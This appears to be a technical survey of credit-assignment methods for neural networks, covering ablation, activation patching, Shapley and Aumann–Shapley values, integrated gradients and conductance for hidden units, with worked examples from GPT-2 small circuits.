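# Integrated gradients, conductance and Aumann–Shapley credit for hidden units

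## Hidden units, ablation and the Shapley value

Integrated gradients and conductance divide credit for a neural network's output among the parts that produced it. Integrated gradients credits the inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt, and conductance extends the calculation to the hidden units between input and output. Both add up gradients along a path, and both are based on the Aumann–Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among infinitely small players. A blunter way to find out what a part does is to switch it off and measure what changes. Switching parts off in every combination leads to the Shapley value, another rule for sharing credit, and the rest of this section judges the path methods against it.

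### Activations, gradients and baselines

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a set of numbers, its activations, as a nonlinear combination of the previous layer's activations. This nonlinearity makes credit hard to assign. In a purely linear network, each part would have the same effect regardless of the others, and the total would be the sum of these effects.

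Here, a hidden unit is any internal quantity that might receive credit. In an image classifier it is often a convolutional filter, which checks for a small pattern across the whole picture. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, it may be a single neuron or an attention head, which moves information from one word position to another. It may also be a learned feature, a pattern of activations that researchers extract with a second model. Units can be very large. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) assigns credit to the 256 "experts" of the language model Mixtral-8x7B, each of which is itself a sizeable network.

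The gradient of the output with respect to a unit is the rate at which the output changes when that unit's activation changes slightly and the later layers respond. Gradients take little compute, because one forward pass computes the output and one backward pass then gives the gradient for every unit. But a gradient describes only small changes around the current activation, whereas a unit's importance concerns the large change from its actual activation to its absence. The analyst must choose a reference value, called the baseline, to represent that absence.

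### Ablation and its replacement values

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with its baseline value and runs the rest of the network as usual. The simplest replacement is zero, and another is the unit's mean activation over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. They generally prefer a third option, activation patching, which takes the replacement from the network's run on a second, contrasting input.

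Their example uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one unit with its saved value, and measures how much the model's scores (logits) for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark, so units that respond only to those shared features have nearly the same value in both runs, and overwriting them has little effect. The experiment therefore picks out units that carry the landmark's identity. Zeroing a unit would instead remove everything it carries, including information common to both prompts.

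Zero ablation can also disrupt components other than the one ablated. The components of a transformer all read from and write to a shared running sum, the residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant component can give later, relevant ones inputs unlike those they normally receive. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains this problem, and in its experiments a model pruned using zero ablation had to keep more components to perform well. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes further replacements, including an activation from a randomly drawn input and a constant tuned to harm performance as little as possible. None of the replacements is neutral, and whether a unit looks important can depend on which one is used.

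### Why one ablation at a time misleads

A toy network with two hidden units, A and B, outputs 1 when both are intact and 0 when both are ablated, so the total credit to share is 1. If the output needs both units (AND), ablating either one alone drops it from 1 to 0, and the two effects sum to 2. If either unit suffices (OR), ablating one alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the output at 1, and the effects sum to 0.

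| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both intact | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only A intact | 0 | 1 |
| Output with only B intact | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both ablated | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the two single-ablation effects | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of the effects of restoring one unit alone | 0 | 2 |

The last row shows the reverse experiment, which starts with everything ablated and restores one unit. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same two cases to show that ablating and restoring are not symmetric. Ablating one unit from the intact network finds both AND units and misses both OR units, and restoring does the opposite. Because most methods for finding circuits start from the intact network, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that these methods leave OR structures partly or wholly undiscovered.

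Something close to the OR case occurs in real models. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small correctly favours "Mary". Three attention heads known as name movers help write that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three shrinks the model's margin for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight backup heads make up most of the loss. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

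The direction of the experiment matters as much here as in the toy. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured the same task over 1,000 pairs of prompts. Restoring one name mover, head 9 of layer 9, to a run on the contrasting prompt raised the margin by 2.575 on average. Ablating that head from the intact run lowered it by only 0.294. The head ranks first among the model's 144 heads by the first measure and twelfth by the second.

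Logic gates still describe these interactions only roughly. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are intact. They also found that ablating all 144 heads reduces the model's performance less (3.68) than ablating just the 26 heads known to perform the task (about 4.8). The other 118 heads help the model when those 26 are intact but hurt it when the 26 are ablated, so no single ablation can describe their effect as a group.

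### The ablation game and the Shapley value

The obvious remedy is to test units in every combination. Let $N$ be a set of $n$ hidden units, and for each subset $S$ let $v(S)$ be the network's output when the units in $S$ are intact and the rest are ablated. The function $v$ is called the ablation game. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) set up such a game for the filters of image classifiers. They replaced the activations of ablated filters with their means, used a performance measure such as accuracy as the output, and did not retrain the network between ablations. An intact unit still computes its activation from its inputs, which ablations elsewhere may have altered. This is how a backup head can compensate when a name mover is ablated.

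Game theorists would call the units players and the subsets coalitions. The Shapley value of a player is, in the words of Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, "his expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Start with every unit ablated and restore the units one by one in a random order. Each unit's marginal contribution is the change in output at the moment of its return, and the Shapley value averages that change over all $n!$ orders:

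$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right],$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of units that come before unit $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders share the same set of predecessors. Grouping them gives an equivalent sum over subsets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right].$$

Ablating unit $i$ from the intact network measures a single term of the sum in the second form, the one in which $S$ contains every other unit. Restoring unit $i$ with all other units ablated measures the term in which $S$ is empty. Each of these two terms has weight $1/n$, and the terms for the other subsets share the remaining weight.

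With two units, each unit returns either first or last, so its Shapley value is the average of the two experiments. In the AND case, the first unit to return contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. In the OR case, the first contributes 1 and the second 0. Each unit comes first in half of the orders, so each receives a credit of one half in both cases, and the credits sum to 1, as they should.

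Shapley's own examples include a market in gloves, where a matched pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. One left glove and one right glove make the AND game, and each owner gets 50 cents. Adding a second right glove mixes the two kinds of logic, because the left glove is indispensable but either right glove will do. The left glove's owner now gets about 67 cents and each right glove's owner about 17. Removing one glove at a time would give effects of 1, 0 and 0. These happen to sum to the correct total but give the right gloves no credit, so checking that credits add up is a weak test of whether the division is sensible.

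### What the axioms settle

The case for the Shapley value over other ways of sharing rests on a uniqueness theorem. Exactly one rule satisfies four conditions:

- The credits add up to the difference between the output with everything intact and the output with everything ablated. Game theorists call this efficiency, and the literature on gradients calls it completeness.
- Two units that make the same difference to every combination of the others get equal credit (symmetry).
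- A unit that never changes the output gets nothing (null player).
- If one game is the sum of two others, the credits in it are the sums of the credits in those two (additivity).

Shapley's original article, reprinted in *A value for n-person games* (2009), uses only three axioms because one of them covers both the total and the null player. For two interchangeable units, the first two conditions force an even split. The three-glove game also requires additivity. It is the sum of two AND games, one for each left-right pair, minus a three-way AND game that corrects for counting the same sale twice. The left glove gets $\tfrac12+\tfrac12-\tfrac13=\tfrac23$ and each right glove gets $\tfrac12-\tfrac13=\tfrac16$. Additivity is also useful in practice because it makes a unit's credit for average performance over many prompts equal to the average of its credits on each prompt.

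The axioms determine how to divide credit in a given game but not which game to use, so switching from zero to mean ablation changes $v$ and may change every credit. The Shapley value also discards some information about the game. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) show in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that it depends only on the differences $v(S)-v(N\setminus S)$ between each subset and its complement. These differences are identical for AND and OR, which is why both give each unit a credit of one half. The credits alone therefore don't show whether the network needs both units or works with either one alone.

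### The cost of every subset

An exact Shapley value for $n$ units requires $v(S)$ for all $2^n$ subsets, and each value takes a separate run of the network. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) computes one inside an attention head by treating the head's query, key and value channels as three players, so there are only eight subsets. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) counts 255 runs for 8 players and about 4.3 billion for 32. (The players there are requests that share a computer, and serving no requests uses no energy, so the empty subset needs no run.) For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the count exceeds $10^{43}$. Ghorbani and Zou worked with 17,216 filters in the image classifier Inception-v3.

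Sampling random orders makes Shapley values feasible to estimate, but it still takes a lot of computation. On a network of 2,976 filters, Ghorbani and Zou's plain sampling took on the order of 100,000 samples per filter. An adaptive scheme focused on finding the top filters needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters. Fumagalli and colleagues tested newer estimators at roughly 100 runs per player, or 11,126 runs for a problem with 101 players. That many runs per player is practical for a hundred units in a small model, but much less so for the connections of a large one.

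### Circuits, edges and faithfulness

Much of the recent work on language models treats the model as a graph and assigns credit to connections as well as units. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between attention layers), and an edge between two nodes means that the second reads what the first wrote to the residual stream. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers propose is responsible for some behaviour, such as completing the sentence about Mary and John.

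Ablating an edge is a finer operation than ablating a unit. It swaps in the baseline value of node $u$ only where node $w$ reads it, and every other node still receives the actual output of $u$. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input to $w$ as

$$\sum_{e=(u,w)} \left[i_e z_u+(1-i_e)z'_u\right],$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the contrasting input, and $i_e$ is 1 if the edge stays intact and 0 if not. The edges are thus the players in an ablation game of their own.

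Faithfulness is how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Hanna and colleagues score it as $(m-b')/(b-b')$, where $m$ is the circuit's performance, $b$ the whole model's performance on the original input and $b'$ its performance on the contrasting one. In the notation of the ablation game, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$\frac{v(C)-v(\emptyset)}{v(N)-v(\emptyset)}.$$

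Circuit faithfulness measures the value of one subset of units, whereas the Shapley value averages over all subsets, so the two can disagree. A circuit consisting of unit A alone has faithfulness 0 in the AND case and 1 in the OR case, although A's Shapley value is one half in both. In the OR case, the circuit is perfectly faithful but leaves out the other unit, so it fails completeness, the separate requirement that a circuit omit nothing important.

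GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Patching them one at a time takes 32,491 runs and has the same problems with AND and OR. The full ablation game would take $2^{32491}$ runs. Hanna and colleagues describe a gradient estimate that scores every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass. Their own refinement averages the gradient at five points along a path from the contrasting input to the original one. Under what conditions do gradients along a path give each part the same credit as ablating every subset would?

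## Theory: the Aumann–Shapley value and integrated gradients

Gradients enter the theory of fair division when the players are very small, because a derivative measures the effect of a very small addition. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players, none of whom matters individually. Economists were then using such games to model mass phenomena. Aumann and Shapley's 1974 book, *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, set out the full theory, and the resulting rule for sharing credit is named after them.

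### A random order of very many players

Suppose a large crowd of players owns $k$ kinds of resource, measured so that the total of each kind is 1. A coalition $S$ holds the amounts $\mu_1(S),\dots,\mu_k(S)$ and can produce $v(S)=f(\mu_1(S),\dots,\mu_k(S))$. Player $i$ owns a tiny amount $w_{ij}$ of resource $j$.

Giving each player an independent arrival time, uniform between 0 and 1, puts the players in random order. When player $i$ arrives at time $t$, every other player is already present with probability $t$. The expected fraction of each resource already present is therefore about $t$, and the actual fraction has variance $t(1-t)\sum_i w_{ij}^2$, which is at most a quarter of the largest single holding. With 10,000 equal players, the standard deviation halfway through is half a percentage point. As the players shrink, this variation disappears, and each arriving player joins an almost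 perfect sample of all the players, with the same fraction $t$ of every resource. Mertens (1983), in *The Shapley Value in the Non Differentiable Case*, explains the role of the random order this way.

Player $i$'s marginal contribution at that moment is approximately $\sum_j w_{ij}\,\partial_j f(t,\dots,t)$, where $\partial_j f$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to resource $j$. Averaging over arrival times gives

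$$\phi_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\int_0^1 \partial_j f(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

This is called the diagonal formula because the points $(t,\dots,t)$ lie on the diagonal of a cube. It replaces the average over a huge number of orders with an integral along that diagonal. The formula leaves out lopsided coalitions because random orders almost never produce them when there are many players.

Neyman (2001) states the precise result in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*. If $f$ has continuous derivatives, the ordinary Shapley values of finite games approach the formula as the largest player shrinks. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) relies on this kind of convergence to explain networks whose input is a function sampled on a grid, since finer grids lead to the same limiting credits. The limit is needed because Aumann and Shapley found no workable probability distribution over all orders of a continuum. Raut (1999),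 in *Aumann-Shapley Random Order Values of Non-Atomic Games*, avoids this problem by allowing only orders generated from a fixed group of rearrangements.

Splitting large players into small ones can change the credits. If output is $f(a,b)=a^2b$, the formula gives the owners of the first resource $\int_0^1 2t^2\,dt=\tfrac23$ and the owners of the second $\tfrac13$. If one player owned all of the first resource and another all of the second, neither could produce anything alone, so the Shapley value would give each a half.

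The formula also requires $f$ to have derivatives along the diagonal. These don't exist in a large glove market, where output is the smaller of the supplies of left and right gloves. When the supplies are equal, adding a left glove leaves output unchanged, but removing one reduces it by a pair. Mertens handles such games by averaging derivatives taken at small random displacements from the diagonal. Neural networks that take a minimum or maximum can have the same problem.

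### Sharing the cost of a joint project

In the 1980s economists applied the idea to shared costs. Let $x_i$ be the demand for service $i$ and $F(x)$ the cost of meeting all demands together. Treat each small unit of demand as a player. A unit arriving in random order finds a scaled-down copy $tx$ of the final demand already in place, so the units of service $i$ together owe

$$x_i\int_0^1 \partial_i F(tx)\,dt.$$

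The price per unit is the marginal cost, averaged while all demands grow in proportion from zero.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) traces the research that followed. Billera and Heath (1982) characterised the rule using a principle of proportionality, and Mirman and Tauman (1982) characterised it similarly. Friedman and Moulin (1999) showed that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property. Friedman (2004) dropped the symmetry requirement from the Shapley axioms and found that a large family of cost-sharing methods satisfies the rest. Each method raises demand from zero to its final level along some path, charges every increase at its marginal cost, and may average the results over several paths. Aumann–Shapley pricing belongs to this family and uses only the straight path.

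### The integrated gradients formula

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, carried the pricing rule over to neural networks. The network's output takes the place of the cost, its input $x$ the place of demand, and a baseline input $x'$ the place of zero demand. The credit for input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_iF\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

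Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let $g(\alpha)=F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$ be the output at a point on the line. Then

$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\partial_iF\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr).$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1)-g(0)=F(x)-F(x')$. Integrating the right side gives the sum of the credits.

Sundararajan and colleagues show why the integral is needed with a one-input network built from a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network computes $z=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)=\min(x,1)$, which rises with $x$ until $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives no credit, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. Its average is $\tfrac12$, so the integrated-gradients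 credit is $2\times\tfrac12=1$.

In practice, a program approximates the integral by summing gradients at a finite number of points. With five evenly spaced steps in this example, at $x=0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6$ and $2$, the estimate is 0.8. This is 0.2 less than the change in output, which violates completeness, so comparing the sum of the credits with that change is a useful check on the step count. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

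Their proof of completeness had a technical gap because it assumed only that $F$ is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point to Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. They fix the proof by requiring $F$ to have bounded steepness (Lipschitz continuity), which common networks satisfy, and to be differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise lists differentiability along the line among the conditions for the method's axioms.

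The second condition can fail in a simple network. Let $F=\max(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The inputs are equal along the whole path, so neither partial derivative exists anywhere on it. A network might compute this maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$. Common software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, which gives all the credit to $x_2$. Writing the function as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+x_1$ instead gives all the credit to $x_1$. If a smooth curve replaces the ReLU, each input gets half the credit. Exact ties along an entire path should be rare in trained networks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that smoothing leaves the credits unchanged in the limit when the path meets such kinks only at isolated points.

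### Axioms and paths

Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they found that existing empirical tests couldn't distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. Four of the axioms adapt Shapley's: completeness, dummy (the null player condition), linearity (additivity extended to weighted sums) and symmetry preservation, which covers only interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines. The new axiom is implementation invariance, which requires that two networks computing the same function get the same credits. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two popular methods at the time, violate it because they pass finite differences back through the network in place of derivatives, and the chain rule doesn't hold for finite differences.

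Completeness, implementation invariance, dummy and linearity don't require a straight line. For any smooth path $\gamma$ from baseline to input, the credits

$$A_i^\gamma=\int_0^1 \partial_iF(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

satisfy all four. Lerma and Lucas illustrate the effect of the path with $F=x_1x_2$, going from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The credit for $x_1$ is the area under the path in the unit square, and the credit for $x_2$ is the area above it. A straight line splits the square evenly. A path along the edges that raises $x_1$ first gives everything to $x_2$, and raising $x_2$ first does the reverse.

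Averaging over the edge paths, one for each order of the inputs, produces the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that this average also satisfies all their axioms. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, the Shapley value gives each input half the credit, whereas integrated gradients gives all of it to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the line. They called the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective" and objected to the Shapley value mainly because it takes a lot of computation. They also worried that mixtures of input and baseline may look unlike anything in the network's training data.

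### The dispute over uniqueness

The 2017 paper claimed that integrated gradients is the only single-path method satisfying the axioms, but later authors found counterexamples to both steps of the argument.

The first step relied on Friedman's theorem for the claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, dummy and linearity. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that Friedman's setting is narrower, because costs there never fall when demand rises and cost shares are never negative. Network outputs can fall as an input rises, and credits can be negative, which allows paths that double back. For $F=x_1x_2$ again, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$, the path through $(0,1)$ and then $(1,1)$ gives $x_1$ a credit of $1$ and $x_2$ a credit of $-1$. The credits add up to the change in output,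 which is zero, but $x_2$ gets a negative credit even though its input value equals its baseline value.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired this step with an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no input get negative credit if moving any input towards its final value never lowers the output. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, this axiom leaves only methods that use a monotone path, along which no input reverses direction, or an average over such paths. The Shapley value is one of those averages, so these axioms don't yet single out the straight line.

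In the second step, symmetry was supposed to pick out the straight line. Lerma and Lucas observed that symmetry preservation applies only to inputs that agree at both ends of the path, so a method can use a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example in which input $i$ moves away from its baseline in proportion to $t^{(x_i-x'_i)^2}$. For $F=x_1x_2$ with a zero baseline and input $(1,\tfrac12)$, integrated gradients gives each input 0.25. The curved path gives 0.4 to $x_1$ and 0.1 to $x_2$ without violating symmetry.

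Affine scale invariance excludes this curve. It requires credits to stay the same when an input's unit of measurement changes, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. If every input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the inputs are equal at both ends of the path. Symmetry then requires them to move together, so the path is a straight line, and it stays straight when the rescaling is undone.

This proof still assumes a single path. The Shapley value also satisfies symmetry and scale invariance, so an author who allows averages over paths needs another reason to reject it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four characterisations of integrated gradients, and a different condition excludes the Shapley value in each:

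| Conditions the Shapley value can also meet | Condition that excludes it |
|---|---|
| Monotone paths, symmetry, affine scale invariance | Use of one path only |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance | Proportionality |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | Symmetric monotonicity |
| Credits for a smooth function are the limit of those for its polynomial approximations | Credit for a product of powers follows the exponents |

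Proportionality requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, each input gets credit in proportion to its size. For $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$ at $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$. The Shapley value gives a half to each, because either input alone would saturate the output. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the output always responds at least as steeply to one input as to another, the first gets at least as much credit per unit of change. Here the two slopes are always equal, so the credit per unit should be equal too, but the Shapley value gives $\tfrac12$ per unit to the first input and $\tfrac16$ per unit to the second. The exponent rule extends the $a^2b$ example. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a share of $100/101$, and the Shapley value gives it a half.

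All of these conditions are easier to reject than dummy or completeness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves find proportionality more natural for costs than for machine learning, and they doubt that a single best method exists. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) shows that axioms determine the integral for a given path but don't determine which path to use.

### Rotating a layer's coordinates

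Hidden layers may offer another reason to prefer the straight line. In a post about attributing one layer's activations to those of an earlier layer, *Interpretability* by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, starts from the premise that a hidden layer has no obviously correct coordinate system, so analysts may describe its activation vector in any basis. If they rotate the axes so that one points along the activation vector, only that component is non-zero. With a zero baseline, the post argues, that component should get all the credit.

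Integrated gradients meets this requirement because a straight line from zero stays in the direction of the vector. The post sketches a proof that no other method does. By Friedman's theorem, the alternatives use monotone paths or averages over them. Any path off the straight line would give some inactive direction non-zero credit, and averaging could not cancel that credit because monotone paths never give negative credit.

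The requirement constrains the choice of method only if the path remains the same curve when the axes rotate. If a method instead chooses a new path in each basis, the inactive components in the rotated basis start and end at zero, so they stay at zero along any monotone path. The active component then gets all the credit under any monotone path method, and the Shapley value meets the requirement, as integrated gradients does.

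The claim about cancellation is wrong even with a fixed curve. Let $u$ and $v$ be coordinates along and perpendicular to the activation vector $(1,1)$. A path that raises the first unit and then the second is monotone in the original coordinates, but $v$ leaves zero and returns. If the output is $uv$, this path gives $v$ a credit of $-\tfrac12$. Raising the second unit first gives $+\tfrac12$, so the average over the two orders is zero.

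A different output rescues the conclusion. For $\tfrac12uv^2$, integration by parts gives the credit for $v$ along any of these paths as

$$\int uv\,dv=-\tfrac12\int v^2\,du,$$

because $v$ is zero at both ends. A path that is monotone in the original coordinates always moves forward in $u$. Its credit for $v$ is therefore negative whenever it leaves the line, and negative numbers cannot average to zero. The same argument works in larger layers, with $v$ any perpendicular direction in which the paths stray. So the straight line is the only choice if the paths are monotone and independent of the basis. The post's four starting axioms don't guarantee monotone paths, however, and non-decreasing positivity or something like it has to fill the gap.

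How much this matters depends on the layer. The premise suits the residual stream of a transformer, which components read through arbitrary linear maps. It suits individual neurons less well, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons' own axes a special role.

### Whether credits should add up

A commenter on Apollo Research's post objected that completeness doesn't seem like a property "we need/want". The commenter also saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline, far from the activations the network produced, and doubted that any sensible method could satisfy completeness. A respondent, who was not especially confident, asked whether the commenter was also sceptical of ordinary Shapley values, and defended completeness as a way to keep credits properly normalised.

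The disagreement is partly about what credit is for. A statement such as "this unit accounts for 30% of the output" requires completeness, because the shares must add up to the whole. Completeness matters less to someone who wants to know what happens when a unit changes. If the output is the AND of two units, ablating either one removes all of it. The two effects add up to twice the output, yet each correctly describes its own ablation. Apollo Research also gives up completeness when it combines credits across many inputs, because it takes their root mean square to keep positive and negative values from cancelling.

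Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned the objection into a theorem about local behaviour, meaning how the output responds when one input moves within a small range around its current value. The idea already works with a single input. Take three functions that equal 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=2$:

- $\min(x,1)$, which is flat around $x=2$;
- $x/2$, which is rising there;
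- a tent that climbs to 2 at $x=1$ and then falls steadily, so that it is falling at $x=2$.

By completeness, each function gives its input a credit of exactly 1, so one cannot tell from the credit whether a small increase in $x$ would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. By linearity, the construction also works for many inputs. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's credit depends only on its own function. An adversary can change that function far from the input's current value to produce any credit.

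The general theorem concerns a user who has to decide between two possible local behaviours after seeing only the credits. Let sensitivity and specificity be the worst-case probabilities of deciding correctly under each behaviour. For any complete and linear method, and any way of reading its credits,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Random guessing does equally well. The theorem requires a model class that includes suitable piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size do, and a baseline with some weight outside the small range. The plain gradient, by contrast, can always detect whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes. At $x=2$ on $\min(x,1)$, the gradient of 0 correctly shows that small changes in $x$ don't affect the output, and the integrated credit of 1 correctly measures how much the output has changed since $x=0$.

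Trained networks might behave better than a worst-case theorem suggests. Bilodeau and colleagues prove one average-case result, for models of the form $ax^n-x$ with a random coefficient $a$. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear credit disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, were close to guessing when used to infer which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to an input. On simple tabular data, local methods such as the gradient could do better. On images, every method was close to guessing, so completeness cannot fully explain the poor results there.

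*Prospector Heads* (2024) responds by dropping both properties from its attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend stating the question precisely and running the model repeatedly on altered inputs to answer it. Ablation is one such test for a hidden unit.

The theorem does not cover ablation to a single baseline value, because a range wide enough to include the ablation would also include the baseline. With only one input, completeness guarantees that the credit equals the change in output that ablation would undo, but this guarantee does not extend to several inputs. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, integrated gradients gives $x_2$ no credit, yet setting $x_2$ alone to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

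## Theory: carrying the path integral to hidden units

Integrated gradients assigns credit only to the inputs. The path integral can be extended to a hidden layer by splitting the network there and writing the output as $F(x)=G(H(x))$, where $H$ computes the layer's activations $y=(y_1,\dots,y_m)$ from the input and $G$ computes the output from those activations. An analyst can then either move the input from its baseline $x'$ to its actual value $x$ and compute the credit that passes through each unit, or treat the activations as inputs and interpolate them directly. The results differ because the activations rarely follow a straight line when the input does.

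The methods give different results even on a very small network with one input $x$, two hidden units $a=x$ and $b=x^2$, and output $F=ab$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, so do both hidden units and the output, so the total credit to share is 1. If each unit is either fully on or fully off, this is the AND case.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined the conductance of a hidden unit as the flow of integrated-gradients credit through it. Their starting point is the chain rule, which splits the gradient for input $i$ into one term per hidden unit:

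$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}=\sum_j \frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Putting a single term of this sum into the integrated-gradients formula gives the credit that reaches input $i$ by way of unit $j$:

$$C_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

with both derivatives taken at the point $x'+\alpha(x-x')$. The conductance of unit $j$ is the total over inputs, $\mathrm{Cond}_j=\sum_i C_{ij}$.

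A layer's conductances add up to the change in output. Summing $C_{ij}$ over the units restores the full gradient inside the integral, so $\sum_j C_{ij}=\mathrm{IG}_i$. Summing $\mathrm{IG}_i$ over the inputs then gives $F(x)-F(x')$, by the completeness of integrated gradients. The order of summation doesn't matter, so $\sum_j \mathrm{Cond}_j=F(x)-F(x')$.

The numbers $C_{ij}$ form a grid with inputs along one side and units along the other. For example, suppose the small network has two inputs, with $a=x_1$ and $b=x_1x_2$, and both inputs rise from 0 to 1 together. At time $t$ the units are again $a=t$ and $b=t^2$, and the gradient of the output is $b=t^2$ for unit $a$ and $a=t$ for unit $b$. Input $x_2$ has no effect on $a$, so the cell for $x_2$ and $a$ is 0. Each of the other three cells is $\int_0^1 t^2\,dt=\tfrac13$.

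| | Through $a$ | Through $b$ | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input $x_1$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Input $x_2$ | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The output is $x_1^2x_2$, and the right-hand column repeats the Aumann–Shapley credits for a function of that form. The bottom row divides the same total among the hidden units. With the single input $x$, the integrals are $\int x^2\,dx=\tfrac13$ for $a$ and $\int x\cdot 2x\,dx=\tfrac23$ for $b$, so the conductances are unchanged.

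Completeness holds for a layer only if the layer carries everything that reaches the output. If $F=y+x$ with $y=x^2$, raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 2. Unit $y$ has a conductance of 1, and the other 1 comes through the direct connection from $x$. Transformers have a similar direct connection at every layer, because the residual stream carries information past each attention head and neuron. The conductances of one layer's heads therefore don't sum to the output change unless the analyst also counts what the stream carries past them. Adding conductances from successive layers is also a mistake, because it counts the same credit more than once.

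Dhamdhere and colleagues list further properties of conductance. A unit has zero conductance if changing it never affects the output, or if changing the inputs never affects it. If the output is a weighted sum $c_1y_1+c_2y_2$, each unit's conductance is its weight times its change in activation. The conductance of a group of units, such as all the positions of a convolutional filter, is the sum of its members' conductances.

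As with inputs, a single gradient misses a unit's importance once the output has saturated. Their examples show that it can also overstate that importance. If the output is $\max(y-1,0)$ with $y=x$, an input of 1.1 gives an output of 0.1. Gradient times activation for the hidden unit $y$ is 1.1, while its conductance is 0.1.

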